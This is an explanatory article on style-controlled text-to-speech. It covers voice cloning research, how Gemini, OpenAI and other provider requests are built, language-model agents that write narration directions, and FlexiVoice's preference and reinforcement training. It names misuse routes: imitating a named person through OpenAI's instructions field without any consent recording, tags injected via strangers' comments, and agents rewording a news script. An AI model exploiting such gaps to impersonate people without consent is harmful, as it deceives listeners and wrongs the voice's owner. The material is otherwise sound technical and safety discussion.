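# Text-to-speech narration with style instructions: how voice and tone are controlled, and how they are misused

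## What synthetic narration is and how it is directed

Text-to-speech (TTS) software turns written text into spoken audio. Synthetic narration is the use of TTS to read a script aloud for a video, podcast or audiobook. Computers have read text aloud for decades, but users now have more control over how the reading sounds. They can pick a voice from a list, describe one in words, or copy one from a few seconds of recording. They can then ask for a tone in plain language, such as "calm and slow", which is called a style instruction. An inline tag is a short cue within the script for something like a sigh or a pause.

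### Words, timbre, prosody and emotion

A human narrator controls four things at once, and a TTS system puts them under different settings.

The words come from the script, but software has to interpret some of them. It has to turn "$200" into "two hundred dollars", for example, and decide whether "1/2" is a half or a date. *Speech Synthesis Markup Language (SSML) Version 1.1* (Baggia, Bagshaw and colleagues, 2010), a web standard for directing synthetic voices, treats this conversion as a separate processing step. A user who dislikes the result can change the spelling in the script.

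The voice setting controls timbre, the sound quality that lets a listener tell one speaker from another. The setting can be the name of a ready-made voice, a reference recording (an audio sample for the model to copy) or a written description. Voice cloning uses recordings of a particular person to generate new speech that sounds like them, while voice design generates a new voice from a description alone.

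Prosody is the pitch, loudness, speed and rhythm of speech. Some systems let users adjust it with numbers, and style instructions and inline tags also change it.

Unlike the other attributes, emotion reaches the listener largely through prosody. Microsoft's developer guide *Customize voice and sound with SSML* describes the "fearful" setting as higher pitch, more vocal energy and a faster rate. The user asks for emotion with a label or a style instruction, and the model sets the pitch and pace. The survey *Towards Controllable Speech Synthesis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Xie, Rong and colleagues, 2024) treats emotion control and prosody control as separate tasks, which is a sensible way to sort research papers, but an instruction like "a tired newsreader" involves both.

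The distinction between timbre and prosody is also blurred. *FC-TTS* (2026) defined speaking style for its listeners as a speaker's habitual patterns, including rate, emotion and rhythm. People recognise each other partly by such habits, so a copy with the right timbre but the wrong rhythm can be a poor likeness, and someone who copies only the rhythm has arguably still taken something personal.

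### From text to sound

Many current systems make speech in stages. *TTSonic* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with fairly typical parts from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

First the system cuts the script into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Chatbots do the same, and TTSonic's developers made its language model by adapting a text model, Qwen3.5, to speech.

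The language model then predicts audio tokens, which are numbers that each stand for a short slice of speech. In TTSonic, each token covers 40 milliseconds and comes from a codebook of 16,384 entries, so a minute of narration takes 1,500 tokens. The model produces them one at a time, each based on the script, the style instruction and the audio tokens so far, and this process sets the pauses, stress and pace.

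A decoder turns the audio tokens into a waveform. In TTSonic's decoder, a flow-matching model starts from random noise and shifts it, along directions learned in training, towards a spectrogram. This spectrogram records how much energy the sound has in each of 80 frequency bands, 50 times a second. A vocoder then converts the spectrogram into the waveform.

The speaker is still missing from this account, and deliberately so. Zhang and colleagues trained their audio tokens on speech recognition, so that the tokens would keep words and prosody and drop most of what identifies the speaker. The voice comes back in at the decoder. With *r* for the reference recording, *i* for the instruction and *y* for the script, cloning with a style instruction comes down to three relations:

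*g* = E(*r*)

*s* ~ p(*s* | *i*, *y*)

*x* = F(*s*, *g*)

E is a network that summarises the speaker as *g*, p is the language model that generates the audio tokens *s*, and F is the decoder that produces the audio *x*. The recording does not affect *s* and the instruction does not affect *g*, so in principle one can change the tone without changing the speaker.

Other systems divide the work less cleanly. In CosyVoice 3, which *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026) describes as widely used, the decoder also receives the reference recording's audio tokens and spectrogram. One of the models released in the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) uses 12.5 time steps a second, with 16 audio tokens in each. The first token of each step carries content and the other 15 carry acoustic detail. Because the tokens already contain much of the sound of the voice, a light decoder is enough. The smaller version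 can begin speaking 97 milliseconds after a request.

### How a few seconds of recording steer the voice

The summary *g* is a speaker embedding, a list of numbers (192 in TTSonic) that describes how a speaker sounds so that software can compare or copy voices.

*Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) described a Google system that could copy a stranger's voice from about five seconds of speech. Systems with many voices usually needed tens of minutes of recordings for each speaker. The Google system used a network trained for speaker verification, the task of deciding whether two recordings come from the same person. This network was trained on 36 million short utterances from 18,000 people, without transcripts. It learned to turn each utterance into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that embeddings of the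 same person were close together and embeddings of different people were far apart. A separate network learned to read text aloud given an embedding. To copy a new voice, the system computed an embedding from the short recording and gave it to this second network, with no retraining.

The clones only partly resembled the real speakers. Raters scored the similarity of pairs of recordings from 1 to 5. Two real recordings of the same person averaged 4.67, and recordings of two different people of the same gender averaged 2.25. Clones of speakers absent from the training data scored 3.28 when compared with the real person. Jia and colleagues also noticed that the output sometimes copied the prosody of the reference recording, although nobody had requested this. When they fed in randomly sampled embeddings, they got usable voices that belonged to no one in the training data, an early form of voice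 design.

VALL-E, the model introduced in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023), instead treats the reference recording as the start of a sequence and continues it, much as a text model continues a paragraph. A three-second recording was enough, according to *VALL-E 2* (2024), the paper on its successor. The continuation keeps the recording's emotion and acoustics as well as the voice, so a clone made from an angry voicemail is likely to sound angry and include the room's echo. The Qwen Team offers both cloning from an embedding, which works in real time, and cloning from a sample with its transcript, which preserves prosody better.

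### From markup to plain words

Markup is the oldest of the controls described here. In SSML, an author adds tags to a passage to raise the pitch, slow the rate or insert a break. Baggia and colleagues caution that the values are "merely indications", that the synthesiser determines the final result, and that features such as pitch contours may need specialised knowledge. SSML also has no tag for grief, so an author who wanted a sad reading had to know which changes of pitch and pace would sound sad.

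Fixed emotion labels spared authors that work. A 2024 version of Microsoft's guide lists more than thirty, including "cheerful", "sad", "whispering" and "newscast", with an intensity from 0.01 to 2. Only some voices support them, and authors can't request a style that isn't on the list. Systems based on labels also took a lot of work to build. Wang, Stanton and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Style Tokens* that people have to annotate the training speech and often disagree about what they hear.

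Wang and colleagues, also at Google, trained a system without labels on 147 hours of audiobooks read by one expressive narrator. One network compressed the prosody of a clip into a list of numbers. Another part compared that list with a small bank of learned "style tokens" (unrelated to audio tokens) and blended the tokens to match it. Given a new clip, the system could read any text in roughly that manner. In side-by-side tests of audiobook passages, listeners preferred it to the plain system by 45.0% to 33.1% with one reference clip and by 40.6% to 32.9% with another, though the second margin was statistically borderline.

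Users had difficulty requesting a particular style because the style tokens had no names and some mixed several attributes, so choosing a low pitch could also slow the pace. A user who wanted a weary, amused reading needed a recording of one. Leng, Guo and colleagues (2024) note in *PromptTTS 2* that such a recording may be hard to find or may not exist.

Written style instructions came next. *PromptTTS* (2022) introduced a system that takes a description and a script separated by a colon, as in "A lady whispers to her friend slowly: everything will go fine, right?" A language model turns the description into a style vector, which guides the speech. In automatic checks, the output matched the request about 90% of the time. Pitch was the least accurate factor, at about 83%.

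That score is good, but the test was narrow. The system controlled five factors: gender, pitch, speed, volume and emotion. With two genders, three levels each for pitch, speed and volume, and five speaking manners for emotion, it reduced every description to one of 270 combinations. Most of the training speech also came from Microsoft's commercial TTS service. The first written prompts were therefore largely an easier way to choose the old labels. However well a model follows a description, much remains unspecified, since many different voices fit "a man with a deep voice".

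PromptTTS also applied one style to the whole utterance. In *VoxInstruct*, Zhou, Qin and colleagues (2024) argued that this resulted from keeping the description separate from the script, so they merged the two. A VoxInstruct user writes something like a line from a novel, with the speech in quotation marks and the manner described around it. The user can also ask for stress on a single word. In a test with 200 such requests, VoxInstruct stressed the right word in 87% of sentences, compared with 66% for PromptTTS. Zhou and colleagues retrained PromptTTS and scored both systems with their own stress detector, so the gap is better evidence than the exact figures. VoxInstruct could also use an instruction with a reference recording to change the delivery of a copied voice.

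The drawback of merging is that the model now has to work out which words to speak and which to treat as instructions. Without an intermediate step devoted to spoken content, the share of wrong words rose from 3% to 26%. Control over emotion also remained unreliable. An automatic classifier detected the requested emotion in 81% of English samples but only 66% of Chinese ones. Whether a voice sounds sad evidently depends on who or what is judging, since listeners in the Chinese test rated VoxInstruct far above PromptTTS for following instructions, while the classifiers rated it slightly below.

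By mid-2025, free-form style prompts were an ordinary commercial feature. *InstructTTSEval* (2025), a benchmark for them, lists ElevenLabs, Hume AI, OpenAI and Google among the suppliers. Labels are still used, though. Given a loose instruction, Zhang and colleagues' model first generates a short plan made of text labels and then generates speech to fit it, so the user no longer has to choose the labels.

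### Inside a media pipeline

Much synthetic narration comes from a media pipeline, a chain of programs that produces a video, podcast or audiobook with narration as one step. In a typical pipeline for short videos, a person or a language model writes the script. A program splits it into scenes and sends the text of each one to a provider, the company or model that generates the speech. The provider returns an audio file. The program measures the file's length, because the narration usually determines how long each picture stays on screen. It then lines up images and subtitles, mixes in music and exports the video.

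The person running the pipeline may control the narration only through a few lines in a settings file that specify the provider, voice and style. They might fill these in once and produce hundreds of videos.

The settings depend on each other. A voice name generally works with only one provider. Microsoft's emotion labels are an addition to SSML, and under the standard such additions work only in software that supports them. A plain-language instruction is easier to reuse across systems, but two models can produce quite different speech from "warm and confident". Mistakes can also go unnoticed, because Microsoft's service ignores any style label it does not recognise and uses its neutral voice instead. An automated pipeline would continue, and a viewer might be the first person to notice the wrong tone.

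### What it is for, and what is in dispute

The good uses Jia and colleagues had in mind in 2018 included restoring the voices of people who have lost them and keeping a speaker's own voice in translation, which is useful for dubbing. People who have lost their voice cannot record hours of new speech, but a few seconds of an old recording could be enough to let them sound like themselves again. Wang and colleagues were thinking of audiobooks and newsreaders, where a flat delivery tires listeners over several hours.

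Jia and colleagues also warned that people could use the method to impersonate someone without consent, but said they had checked its voices and found them easy to distinguish from real ones. That finding is less reassuring now for anyone judging by ear, because six years later *VALL-E 2* reported cloned speech on a par with human recordings.

Synthetic narration raises three questions. The first is whose voice it is. Some providers ask for a recording of the voice's owner giving permission to copy it, and in some places the law recognises a right of publicity, a person's right to control commercial use of their name, likeness or voice. The second is how the tone affects listeners, since a user who can specify warmth or urgency for each sentence can use it to influence people who are deciding whom to trust. The third is whether listeners know that the voice is synthetic. A watermark, an inaudible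 signal in the audio, lets software recognise generated speech later, and content credentials (the C2PA standard) attach signed data to a file recording how it was made, but neither helps someone who only hears the voice over the phone.

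## A narration request in Gemini 3.8 and OpenAI's speech services

The sentence "The river rose four metres overnight" should sound calm in a news roundup, but in a flood alert it should sound urgent enough that people near the river start moving. Since the words are the same in both, the tone has to come from the other settings that a narration pipeline sends with the script.

### One sentence, two readings

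Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS and a cheaper version, Flash-Lite, on 23 September 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them*. The developer guide for both, Google's *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)*, sets out the fields of a request. Filled in for the river, the main ones might look like this:

| What it controls | Field | Calm news | Urgent warning |
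|---|---|---|---|
| Model | `model` | gemini-3.8-flash-tts | gemini-3.8-flash-tts |
| Words | `text` | The river rose four metres overnight. | The river rose four metres `<short pause>` overnight. |
| Tone | `style` | calm and even | urgent, speaking rapidly |
| Voice | `voice` | Charon | Charon |
| Audio format | `mime_type` | audio/wav | audio/wav |

By default, Google returns a WAV file with 24,000 samples a second at two bytes each, so three seconds of speech take about 144 kilobytes. A developer sending a flood alert by phone could instead request one of two 8-bit formats that telephone systems use.

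The pause, written as an inline tag, is the only direction inside the script. Google uses the style field for directions that apply to the whole passage, such as an emotion, a pace or a whisper, and tags for things that happen at one point, such as a cough, a sigh or a pause. If the mood changes halfway through, the pipeline has to split the passage and give each part its own style.

Users can also stress a word by typing it in capitals, as in "FOUR metres". This is convenient, but pipelines often make subtitles from the same script. In that case the capitals will appear on screen, and so will the tags unless the program strips them out.

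### Why style has its own field

With earlier Gemini speech models, users wrote their directions into the same text as the script, such as "Say cheerfully: Have a wonderful day!" As with VoxInstruct's merged prompts, the model could confuse the two and either read "say cheerfully" aloud or leave out part of the script.

Gemini 3.8 reads the text field word for word, apart from the tags, so a novelist can include the line "Say it slowly: I am leaving" and expect to hear all of it.

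The separation should also help when a pipeline narrates text written by strangers, such as viewers' comments. If a comment begins "Read this in a furious voice", the model should speak those words in the normal tone. Tags still work inside the transcript, though, so a commenter could presumably add a sound such as a scream. A careful developer would remove angle brackets from other people's text.

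Google advises users to try a request with the style field empty first, because most requests need no style instruction, and then to add a few words where a passage needs them. Long character descriptions and "Director's Notes" are the most common cause of voice drift, where the speaker starts to sound like someone else. According to Google, any extra text makes drift worse, even an instruction to keep the voice the same.

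In TTSonic, described above, the instruction could not affect the speaker's timbre. Gemini evidently separates the two less completely, so a developer who sends three paragraphs about a weary flood correspondent with every scene may get narration that sounds like several different people.

### Four ways to obtain a voice

Google's alternative is to set the character when choosing the voice. The simplest way is to pick one of 30 studio voices, each with a one-word description, such as "informative" for Charon and "upbeat" for Puck.

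According to Constantin, a much larger library also offers more than 2,000 ready-made voices, including regional varieties such as Quebec French and Scots English. A program can search the library by accent, pitch or intended use, for example to find a low-pitched British voice suited to news.

With voice design, the user describes a role, an accent and a character. Google's examples include a high-energy DJ from Melbourne and a Japanese dragon. The service returns an audio sample and an identifier, and the pipeline puts that identifier in the voice field from then on. The long description of the weary correspondent belongs in this step, where the user writes it once.

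The last option is cloning, which Google calls voice replication. It takes a 30-second reference recording and a consent recording from the voice's owner.

Any customer can use a ready-made voice, so the voice that narrates a flood alert may also appear in advertisements. Designed and cloned voices belong to a project, which can store up to 200 of them. Google deletes any that go unused for a year, so a flood series that skips a season could lose its narrator. These voices also can't share a request with a second speaker. To have a designed anchor talk to a cloned reporter, developers have to generate each turn separately and join the audio.

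### OpenAI's instructions field

A request to gpt-4o-mini-tts, the OpenAI speech model that accepts style instructions, has similar parts under different names. The script goes in `input`, the voice in `voice` and the tone in `instructions`, where a user might write "Speak in a calm, even tone." The model has 13 built-in voices, including coral and onyx, and returns an MP3 file by default.

OpenAI's developer guide, *Text to speech*, lists what instructions can control: accent, emotional range, intonation, impressions, speed, tone and whispering. All of these except impressions describe how a voice delivers a line. An impression is ordinarily an imitation of someone, which could be a type, such as a gruff sea captain, or a real politician. The list doesn't explain the word.

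OpenAI's guide to custom voices is stricter. Customers have been able to design a voice from a description since October 2026, and the guide tells them to describe vocal qualities and not to request an imitation of a named person, public figure or fictional character. Customers who copy a voice from a recording must also supply a consent recording. An impression made through the instructions field involves no recording of the person, so a consent check has nothing to compare.

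Such an impression might not be very convincing, because the voice still has to be one of the 13 or an approved custom voice. An instruction would probably capture a politician's accent and rhythm better than their timbre, though that might be enough for a short clip over a bad phone line.

This way of requesting speech is about to end. OpenAI announced on 1 October 2026 that it would shut down gpt-4o-mini-tts and its two older speech models, tts-1 and tts-1-hd, on 6 January 2027. The recommended replacement, gpt-realtime-2.1-mini, is built for live conversation and does not accept requests in the old format. To get a narration from it, a developer sends the script as a user's chat message and adds an instruction, which in OpenAI's example is "Read the user's text aloud without adding commentary."

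OpenAI is moving in the opposite direction from Google. Gemini 3.8 has a text field for the words to be read aloud, whereas OpenAI's replacement has to be instructed to read them and might not follow that instruction. A conversational model that receives "The river rose four metres overnight" could ask whether everyone is safe instead of reading the sentence.

In *Gpt-realtime now shows "Deprecated"*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a team moving an automated calling system to the new model reported that the model spoke its own commentary aloud, such as "Let me continue with the call…", despite instructions not to. This is one team's experience with a complicated call script, and plain narration may well go better.

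Voices designed from a description don't solve the problem for narrators either. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, voice design opened to all API customers on 16 October, but the voices work only with GPT-Live, another conversational system.

### What changes with the provider

OpenAI's notice forced some of its customers to look elsewhere. Jason Snell, who runs the technology site Six Colors, had been using an OpenAI voice for an audio newsletter for six months. *OpenAI silences familiar voices* (Snell, 2026) explains that he had picked one of the company's least advanced voices because most modern models occasionally left out, rewrote or invented text.

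Snell tested alternatives for a week and chose Eleven v4, which ElevenLabs had released on 28 September. It costs him dollars a month instead of pennies. He now has a program transcribe every audio file back into text and check it against the article. He calls this a ridiculous round trip, but it lets him use a more expressive model.

Snell could not keep the voice, but he was more worried about Listen Later, an app that turns saved articles into podcasts and relies on the same OpenAI voices. Many of its users are visually impaired, and some customers have listened to their chosen voice for years. A similar voice from another company may be easy to find, but it will still be unfamiliar to them.

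The rest of the request needs rewriting as well:

| Service | Where the script goes | Where the tone goes | Voice | Default output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS | `text` | `style` | e.g. Charon | WAV file |
| gpt-4o-mini-tts | `input` | `instructions` | e.g. coral | MP3 file |
| gpt-realtime-2.1-mini | a message in a conversation | `instructions`, with the order to read aloud | a slightly different list | live audio |
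| Gemini 2.5 through fal | `prompt` | `style_instructions` | e.g. Charon | MP3 file |

Inline tags also differ, with Gemini 3.8 using angle brackets and Eleven v4 using square ones. *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model*, by ElevenLabs' founders Staniszewski and Dabkowski (2026), gives examples ranging from `[laughs]` to `[light rain]`. Rain would suit the river, but Google advises against sound-effect tags, so a script written for one service may need editing for the other.

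If the new provider does not support a direction, the model may ignore it or read it aloud. When the model ignores it, as Microsoft's service does with unknown style labels, the flood warning sounds neutral. Inworld, a voice company, warns in *Prompting for TTS-2*, its guide to writing directions in square brackets, that its older models may speak a phrase like "say with a hint of amusement" instead of acting on it. Reading the direction aloud is embarrassing, but Snell's transcription check would catch it. The neutral warning is more dangerous because every word is correct, so the check would miss the problem.

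Some developers avoid part of this work by using fal, a service that sells access to many companies' models through one account. In late November 2026, two months after Gemini 3.8 came out, fal's Gemini speech page still offered only two models, both from the 2.5 generation. The page's `style_instructions` field looks like Google's separate style field, but fal adds its contents to the front of the prompt, so the model receives one block of text and must again separate the direction from the script. Someone who picks "Gemini" from a pipeline's menu could easily miss both differences.

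Providers differ in their rules as well as their request fields. OpenAI requires its customers to tell listeners that the voice is AI-generated. Google puts its SynthID watermark in every clip and adds content credentials to cloned voices. fal checks the input text for safety by default, and customers need authorisation to switch the check off. xAI, the company behind Grok, requires only one field in a request for a custom voice, a reference recording of up to two minutes, although it may deal with consent elsewhere. Changing one line in a pipeline's settings file can switch the provider, and the person who changes it may not realise that this also changes what they are allowed to do and how others can recognise the audio as AI-generated.

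Staying with one provider is usually easier. Fish Audio released a new model, S3 Pro, on 2 December 2026. Customers of the previous model can switch by changing one setting, and bracketed directions work as before. The new model's main selling point is accuracy. *Fish Audio S3 Pro* (Cao, 2026) reports a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in which human reviewers judged that the model read 95.8% of difficult passages correctly, compared with 91.7% for Eleven v4 and 88.1% for Fish Audio's previous model. The passages included names, dates, units and email addresses. A script with "4 m" instead of "four metres" is a small example of the difficulty. In a flood warning, misreading that number would be worse than using the wrong tone.

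Even so, upgrading from earlier Gemini models to 3.8 can break things. Developers have to take their directions out of the script. They may also have to delete code that turned Google's raw audio into a WAV file, because the new models already return one.

### When a language model writes the directions

So far a person has chosen "calm and even" or "urgent". In many pipelines a language model now does it.

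Google Cloud publishes instructions for writing narration requests in *Genmedia Voice Director*, a skill. A skill is a file that an AI agent (a language model that can operate other software) loads for a particular job. Under these instructions, the agent is to act as an expert audio director and treat the speech model as its voice actor. For each narration, the agent writes a character profile, a scene, and notes on style, accent and pace, followed by the script with emotion tags. It can also request three different takes of a line at once.

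Given the sentence about the river, an agent might invent a veteran reporter on a wet bridge at dawn, request a breathless pace and put `[tension]` before the sentence. It might also change the sentence, because the skill's instructions are to match the script's topic and writing style to the directions and to give the speech model emotionally rich text. That is reasonable for a radio drama, but in a news pipeline it could lead the agent to write that the river "surged" instead of rose. A transcription check would miss the change if it compared the audio with the agent's version of the script.

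The skill was also out of date by the autumn. Google Cloud wrote it for Gemini 3.1 and 2.5, and it uses long profiles and notes, which cause voice drift according to Google's guide to 3.8. If an agent put the whole prompt into the new model's text field, the model would presumably also read the part about the wet bridge aloud.

Inworld offers blocks of text for developers to paste into a language model's system prompt, so that the model adds tone tags as it writes. The block for customer support and sales tells the model to sound concerned, with a measured pace and a low tone, when it acknowledges a customer's problem. It also suggests capitalizing important words, as in "This offer expires TONIGHT". The block for companion chatbots calls for a quiet, warm and gentle voice in "intimate or private moments", along with filler words such as "um" where a person would pause.

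Several people and models shape the tone in these cases. A caller hears concern because an Inworld employee wrote the rule, a developer pasted it in, a language model classified the caller's problem as worth acknowledging and added a tag, and a speech model turned the tag into pitch and pace. The people involved may never have thought about this particular caller.

The developer is still responsible, because they decided to let a model choose and can limit its choices. Inworld shares some of the responsibility, since its template specifies concern in a particular situation and leaves the language model little to decide. The voice director skill leaves the model much more to decide, so the result is harder to predict and whoever runs the pipeline has more reason to check it.

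As the flood example shows, they need to check that the tone fits the event. A language model given only one sentence of a script cannot tell whether the river rose last night or in 1953. If it guesses last night, a history video will be narrated like an urgent warning. A safety check on the text would probably pass the sentence in either tone, and transcripts of the two readings would be identical. The provider cannot tell either, because it receives only the sentence and a style.

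Some protections can only come from the provider. Because it controls the model, it can watermark every clip, refuse to clone a voice without consent and close the accounts of customers who break its rules. A developer who builds a pipeline can't impose these protections on other people's pipelines, and a developer who intends misuse would not want them.

The pipeline's operator is mostly responsible for the tone, since they know what the video is for and who will hear it. The operator can give the agent a short list of permitted styles and save the style instruction with each audio file, so that someone can later find out why it sounded that way. The program should stop when a provider doesn't support a direction, and a person should listen to some of the output. The operator also has to tell the audience that the voice is synthetic and make sure editing doesn't remove the provider's marks.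 For the river, a sensible rule would be that the agent may choose any style on the list except the urgent one, which needs a person to confirm that there is a flood.

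## FlexiVoice: training a model to keep a voice and change its tone

A cloned voice tends to keep the mood of the recording it was cloned from, so a sad recording with the style instruction "cheerful" may still produce sad speech. In *FlexiVoice* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, and Huawei, describe a way to train a speech model to avoid this. They presented it at ICLR, a major machine learning conference.

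### How much of the mood comes through

Chen and colleagues measured the problem by giving the model conflicting inputs. They asked for one of five emotions, supplied a plain sentence such as "Today is Monday", and added a recording of the speaker in a different mood. An emotion classifier then labelled the output. Before the special training, their model produced the requested emotion in 48.8% of English cases and the recording's emotion in 32.2%. In Chinese, it produced the recording's emotion more often (38.0%) than the requested one (22.4%). Li, Jin and colleagues note in *ReStyle-TTS* (2026) that cloning models in general inherit the style of their samples.

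The script can also interfere with the style instruction. When the words were emotional and the instruction asked for a different emotion (a happy reading of "I'm so sad that it's raining outside", for example), PromptTTS's speech matched the instruction in 15% of cases and the words in 41%. Users often want the tone to match the words, but not for sarcasm, or for a newsreader who has to stay calm while quoting a furious politician.

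TTSonic, described above, avoids part of the problem by keeping the recording away from its language model. FlexiVoice gives the recording's audio tokens to the language model along with the instruction and the script. In the earlier notation, *s* ~ p(*s* | *i*, *y*) becomes

*s* ~ p(*s* | *i*, *y*, *r*)

and the model continues from the recording, mood included, much as VALL-E does. Chen and colleagues leave this connection in place and train the model to take only the voice from it.

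### The base model and its data

Chen and colleagues built FlexiVoice from Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, a text model with about 3.8 billion parameters. They added 16,384 audio tokens to its vocabulary and trained it to predict a clip's audio tokens from the script and an instruction.

The training speech came from Emilia, a large collection of audio from podcasts and video sites, and from eight smaller datasets totalling about 9,700 hours. Most of the smaller datasets pair speech with a description of how it sounds. Chen and colleagues made the largest of them, at 4,316 hours, by giving DeepSeek-V3, a text model, the transcript of each clip with the title and tags of its source video, and asking it to infer the delivery. They did not analyse the audio. Their prompt included an example of a good answer, for a line of commentary from a video game final: "Professional and passionate esports commentary,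 delivered with excitement and enthusiasm."

This is an easy way to get natural-sounding instructions for thousands of hours of speech, but each instruction describes how a clip ought to sound, so a commentator would get the same label even if they sounded bored. DeepSeek-V3 also rated how informative each title was, so that Chen and colleagues could discard the useless ones.

The rest of that dataset is voice acting from two popular games. DeepSeek-V3 identified many of the characters from their names and generated descriptions of how each would deliver a line. Some of FlexiVoice's expressive range therefore comes from professional actors. Chen and colleagues say they used publicly available or licensed material, but that does not establish whether the actors agreed to this use.

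### Learning from pairs

The first stage of the special training uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request, with one marked as better. Chen and colleagues took their pairs from a dataset in which each speaker reads the same sentences in several emotions. In one pair, the instruction is to sound angry, the script is "What are you waiting for? man." and the sample is a neutral recording of the speaker. The preferred answer is that speaker's angry reading, and the rejected one is their sad reading. Since both readings have the same voice and words, the model learns mainly from the difference in emotion.

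For one pair, the quantity that training reduces is

*L* = −log σ(β(*d*⁺ − *d*⁻))

*d*⁺ = log [p(*s*⁺ | *c*) / p₀(*s*⁺ | *c*)]

*d*⁻ = log [p(*s*⁻ | *c*) / p₀(*s*⁻ | *c*)]

Here *c* is the model's full input, made up of the instruction, the script and the sample. *s*⁺ is the preferred reading as a sequence of audio tokens, and *s*⁻ is the rejected one. The model in training is p, and p₀ is a frozen copy from before this stage. *d*⁺ measures how much more likely the preferred reading has become since the stage began, and *d*⁻ does the same for the rejected reading. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. β, set to 0.1, controls how far the model can move from the frozen copy. Training reduces the average of *L* over all the pairs.

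At the start, p and p₀ are identical, so both *d* terms are zero and *L* is about 0.69. If the angry reading becomes ten times as likely and the sad one a tenth as likely, *d*⁺ − *d*⁻ is about 4.6. β reduces this to 0.46, and *L* falls to about 0.49.

This stage took about two hours on eight GPUs and brought most of the improvement. Average accuracy across four English tests of emotion control rose from 54.9% to 83.2%, and the two longer stages that followed added another 5.5 points. Although the pairs used only neutral samples, accuracy with conflicting samples rose from 48.8% to 72.2%.

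### Learning from scores

DPO needs a recording of the correct output, but no dataset has every speaker reading every script in every mood. In the second stage, the model instead generates its own attempts and other software scores them. This stage uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the AI company DeepSeek introduced in work on mathematical reasoning.

Chen and colleagues assembled about 20,000 requests from everyday dialogue and assigned each a random emotion, which often clashed with the words. One sample in ten was itself emotional. For each request, the model produced eight readings. An emotion classifier gave each reading a score *e* between 0 and 1, the probability that it expressed the requested emotion. A speaker verification system gave a score *v* of 1 if it judged that the reading and the sample came from the same person, and 0 otherwise. Each reading then received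 an advantage, a number that states how good it was compared with the rest of its group:

*A*ₖ = (*e*ₖ − mean(*e*)) / std(*e*) + (*v*ₖ − mean(*v*)) / std(*v*)

The subscript *k* is the number of the reading, and the mean and the standard deviation (std) are taken over the group.

Here is the calculation with four readings and invented scores, for a sad sample and the instruction "happy":

| Reading | *e* | *v* | Emotion part | Speaker part | Advantage |
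|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Happy, wrong voice | 0.8 | 0 | +1.00 | −1.73 | −0.73 |
| 2. Happy, right voice | 0.8 | 1 | +1.00 | +0.58 | +1.58 |
| 3. Sad, right voice | 0.2 | 1 | −1.00 | +0.58 | −0.42 |
| 4. Sad, right voice | 0.2 | 1 | −1.00 | +0.58 | −0.42 |

The emotion scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so the second reading gets (0.8 − 0.5)/0.3 = 1 for emotion. The speaker scores have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.433, so it gets (1 − 0.75)/0.433 = 0.58 for voice. Adding the two gives an advantage of 1.58. The first reading sounds just as happy but has the lowest advantage, because it is the only one that did not keep the speaker's voice.

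Calculating the two parts separately matters because adding the raw scores first could give a happy reading in the wrong voice the same total as a sad reading in the right one. Training would then treat the two readings the same way. *GDPO* (2026) makes this argument for methods that use several rewards in general.

Dividing by the standard deviation has the drawback of giving extra weight to groups whose scores barely differ, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. With emotion scores of 0.51, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.49, the emotion parts would still be +1 and −1, although nobody could hear the difference.

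Training then makes the tokens of readings with a positive advantage more likely and those of the others less likely. In the standard form of GRPO, as *PEAR* (2025) sets it out, the quantity to increase is

*J* = mean[ min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*) ] − β*D*

where the mean is over the tokens of each reading and then over the readings. For each token, ρ is its probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the version that generated the reading. The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is a small number, so that one lucky reading can't change the model very much. *D* measures how far the model has drifted from a frozen copy, and β (again 0.1) sets the penalty for drifting.

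Chen and colleagues also tried a graded score for similarity between speaker embeddings, but the model improved little or got worse. The embeddings contained pitch and emotion as well as timbre, so the same person scored as less similar when they sounded excited, and the two scores conflicted. A yes-or-no speaker score let the model change the delivery as long as the speaker remained recognisable.

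The third stage covers instructions that go beyond naming an emotion. DeepSeek-V3 wrote most of the 14,000 instructions, which range from lists of acoustic properties to everyday scenarios. A simple classifier can't check whether speech fits such instructions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would have cost too much at this scale, so Chen and colleagues used a smaller model, Kimi-Audio, to give a yes or no answer. Its agreement with Gemini was moderate, at 0.60 to 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0.5. Most of this stage used no voice sample, because an instruction to sound like an old man would conflict with a recording of a young woman.

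The order of the stages mattered too. When the third stage came before the second, the final model scored 74.8 on complex English instructions instead of 79.3, apparently because the later training on simple emotions undid some of what it had learned. Running the two stages together gave 75.5. Even in the best order, accuracy with conflicting English samples fell from 80.2% after the second stage to 78.2% after the third.

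### How well it works

These are the English results of the test with conflicting samples:

| Model | Requested emotion | Sample's emotion | Accepted as the same speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice2 | 61.0% | 14.4% | 99.8% |
| VoxInstruct | 49.7% | 23.9% | 90.6% |
| FlexiVoice before the three stages | 48.8% | 32.2% | 99.4% |
| FlexiVoice | 78.2% | 10.6% | 95.8% |

In Chinese, FlexiVoice produced the requested emotion in 75.8% of cases, up from 22.4%. The effect of emotional words in the script shrank even more. When the script conflicted with the requested emotion and no voice sample was given, accuracy in English rose from 39.4% to 89.4%.

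The improvement is real but probably smaller than it looks, because the same emotion classifier and speaker verification system scored both the training and the test. When the Chinese test used plain sentences and no sample, the classifier recognised the intended emotion in 99.8% of FlexiVoice's readings but only 61.6% of the original human recordings. The human speakers may have been subtle, but it's more likely that FlexiVoice had learned what this classifier responds to.

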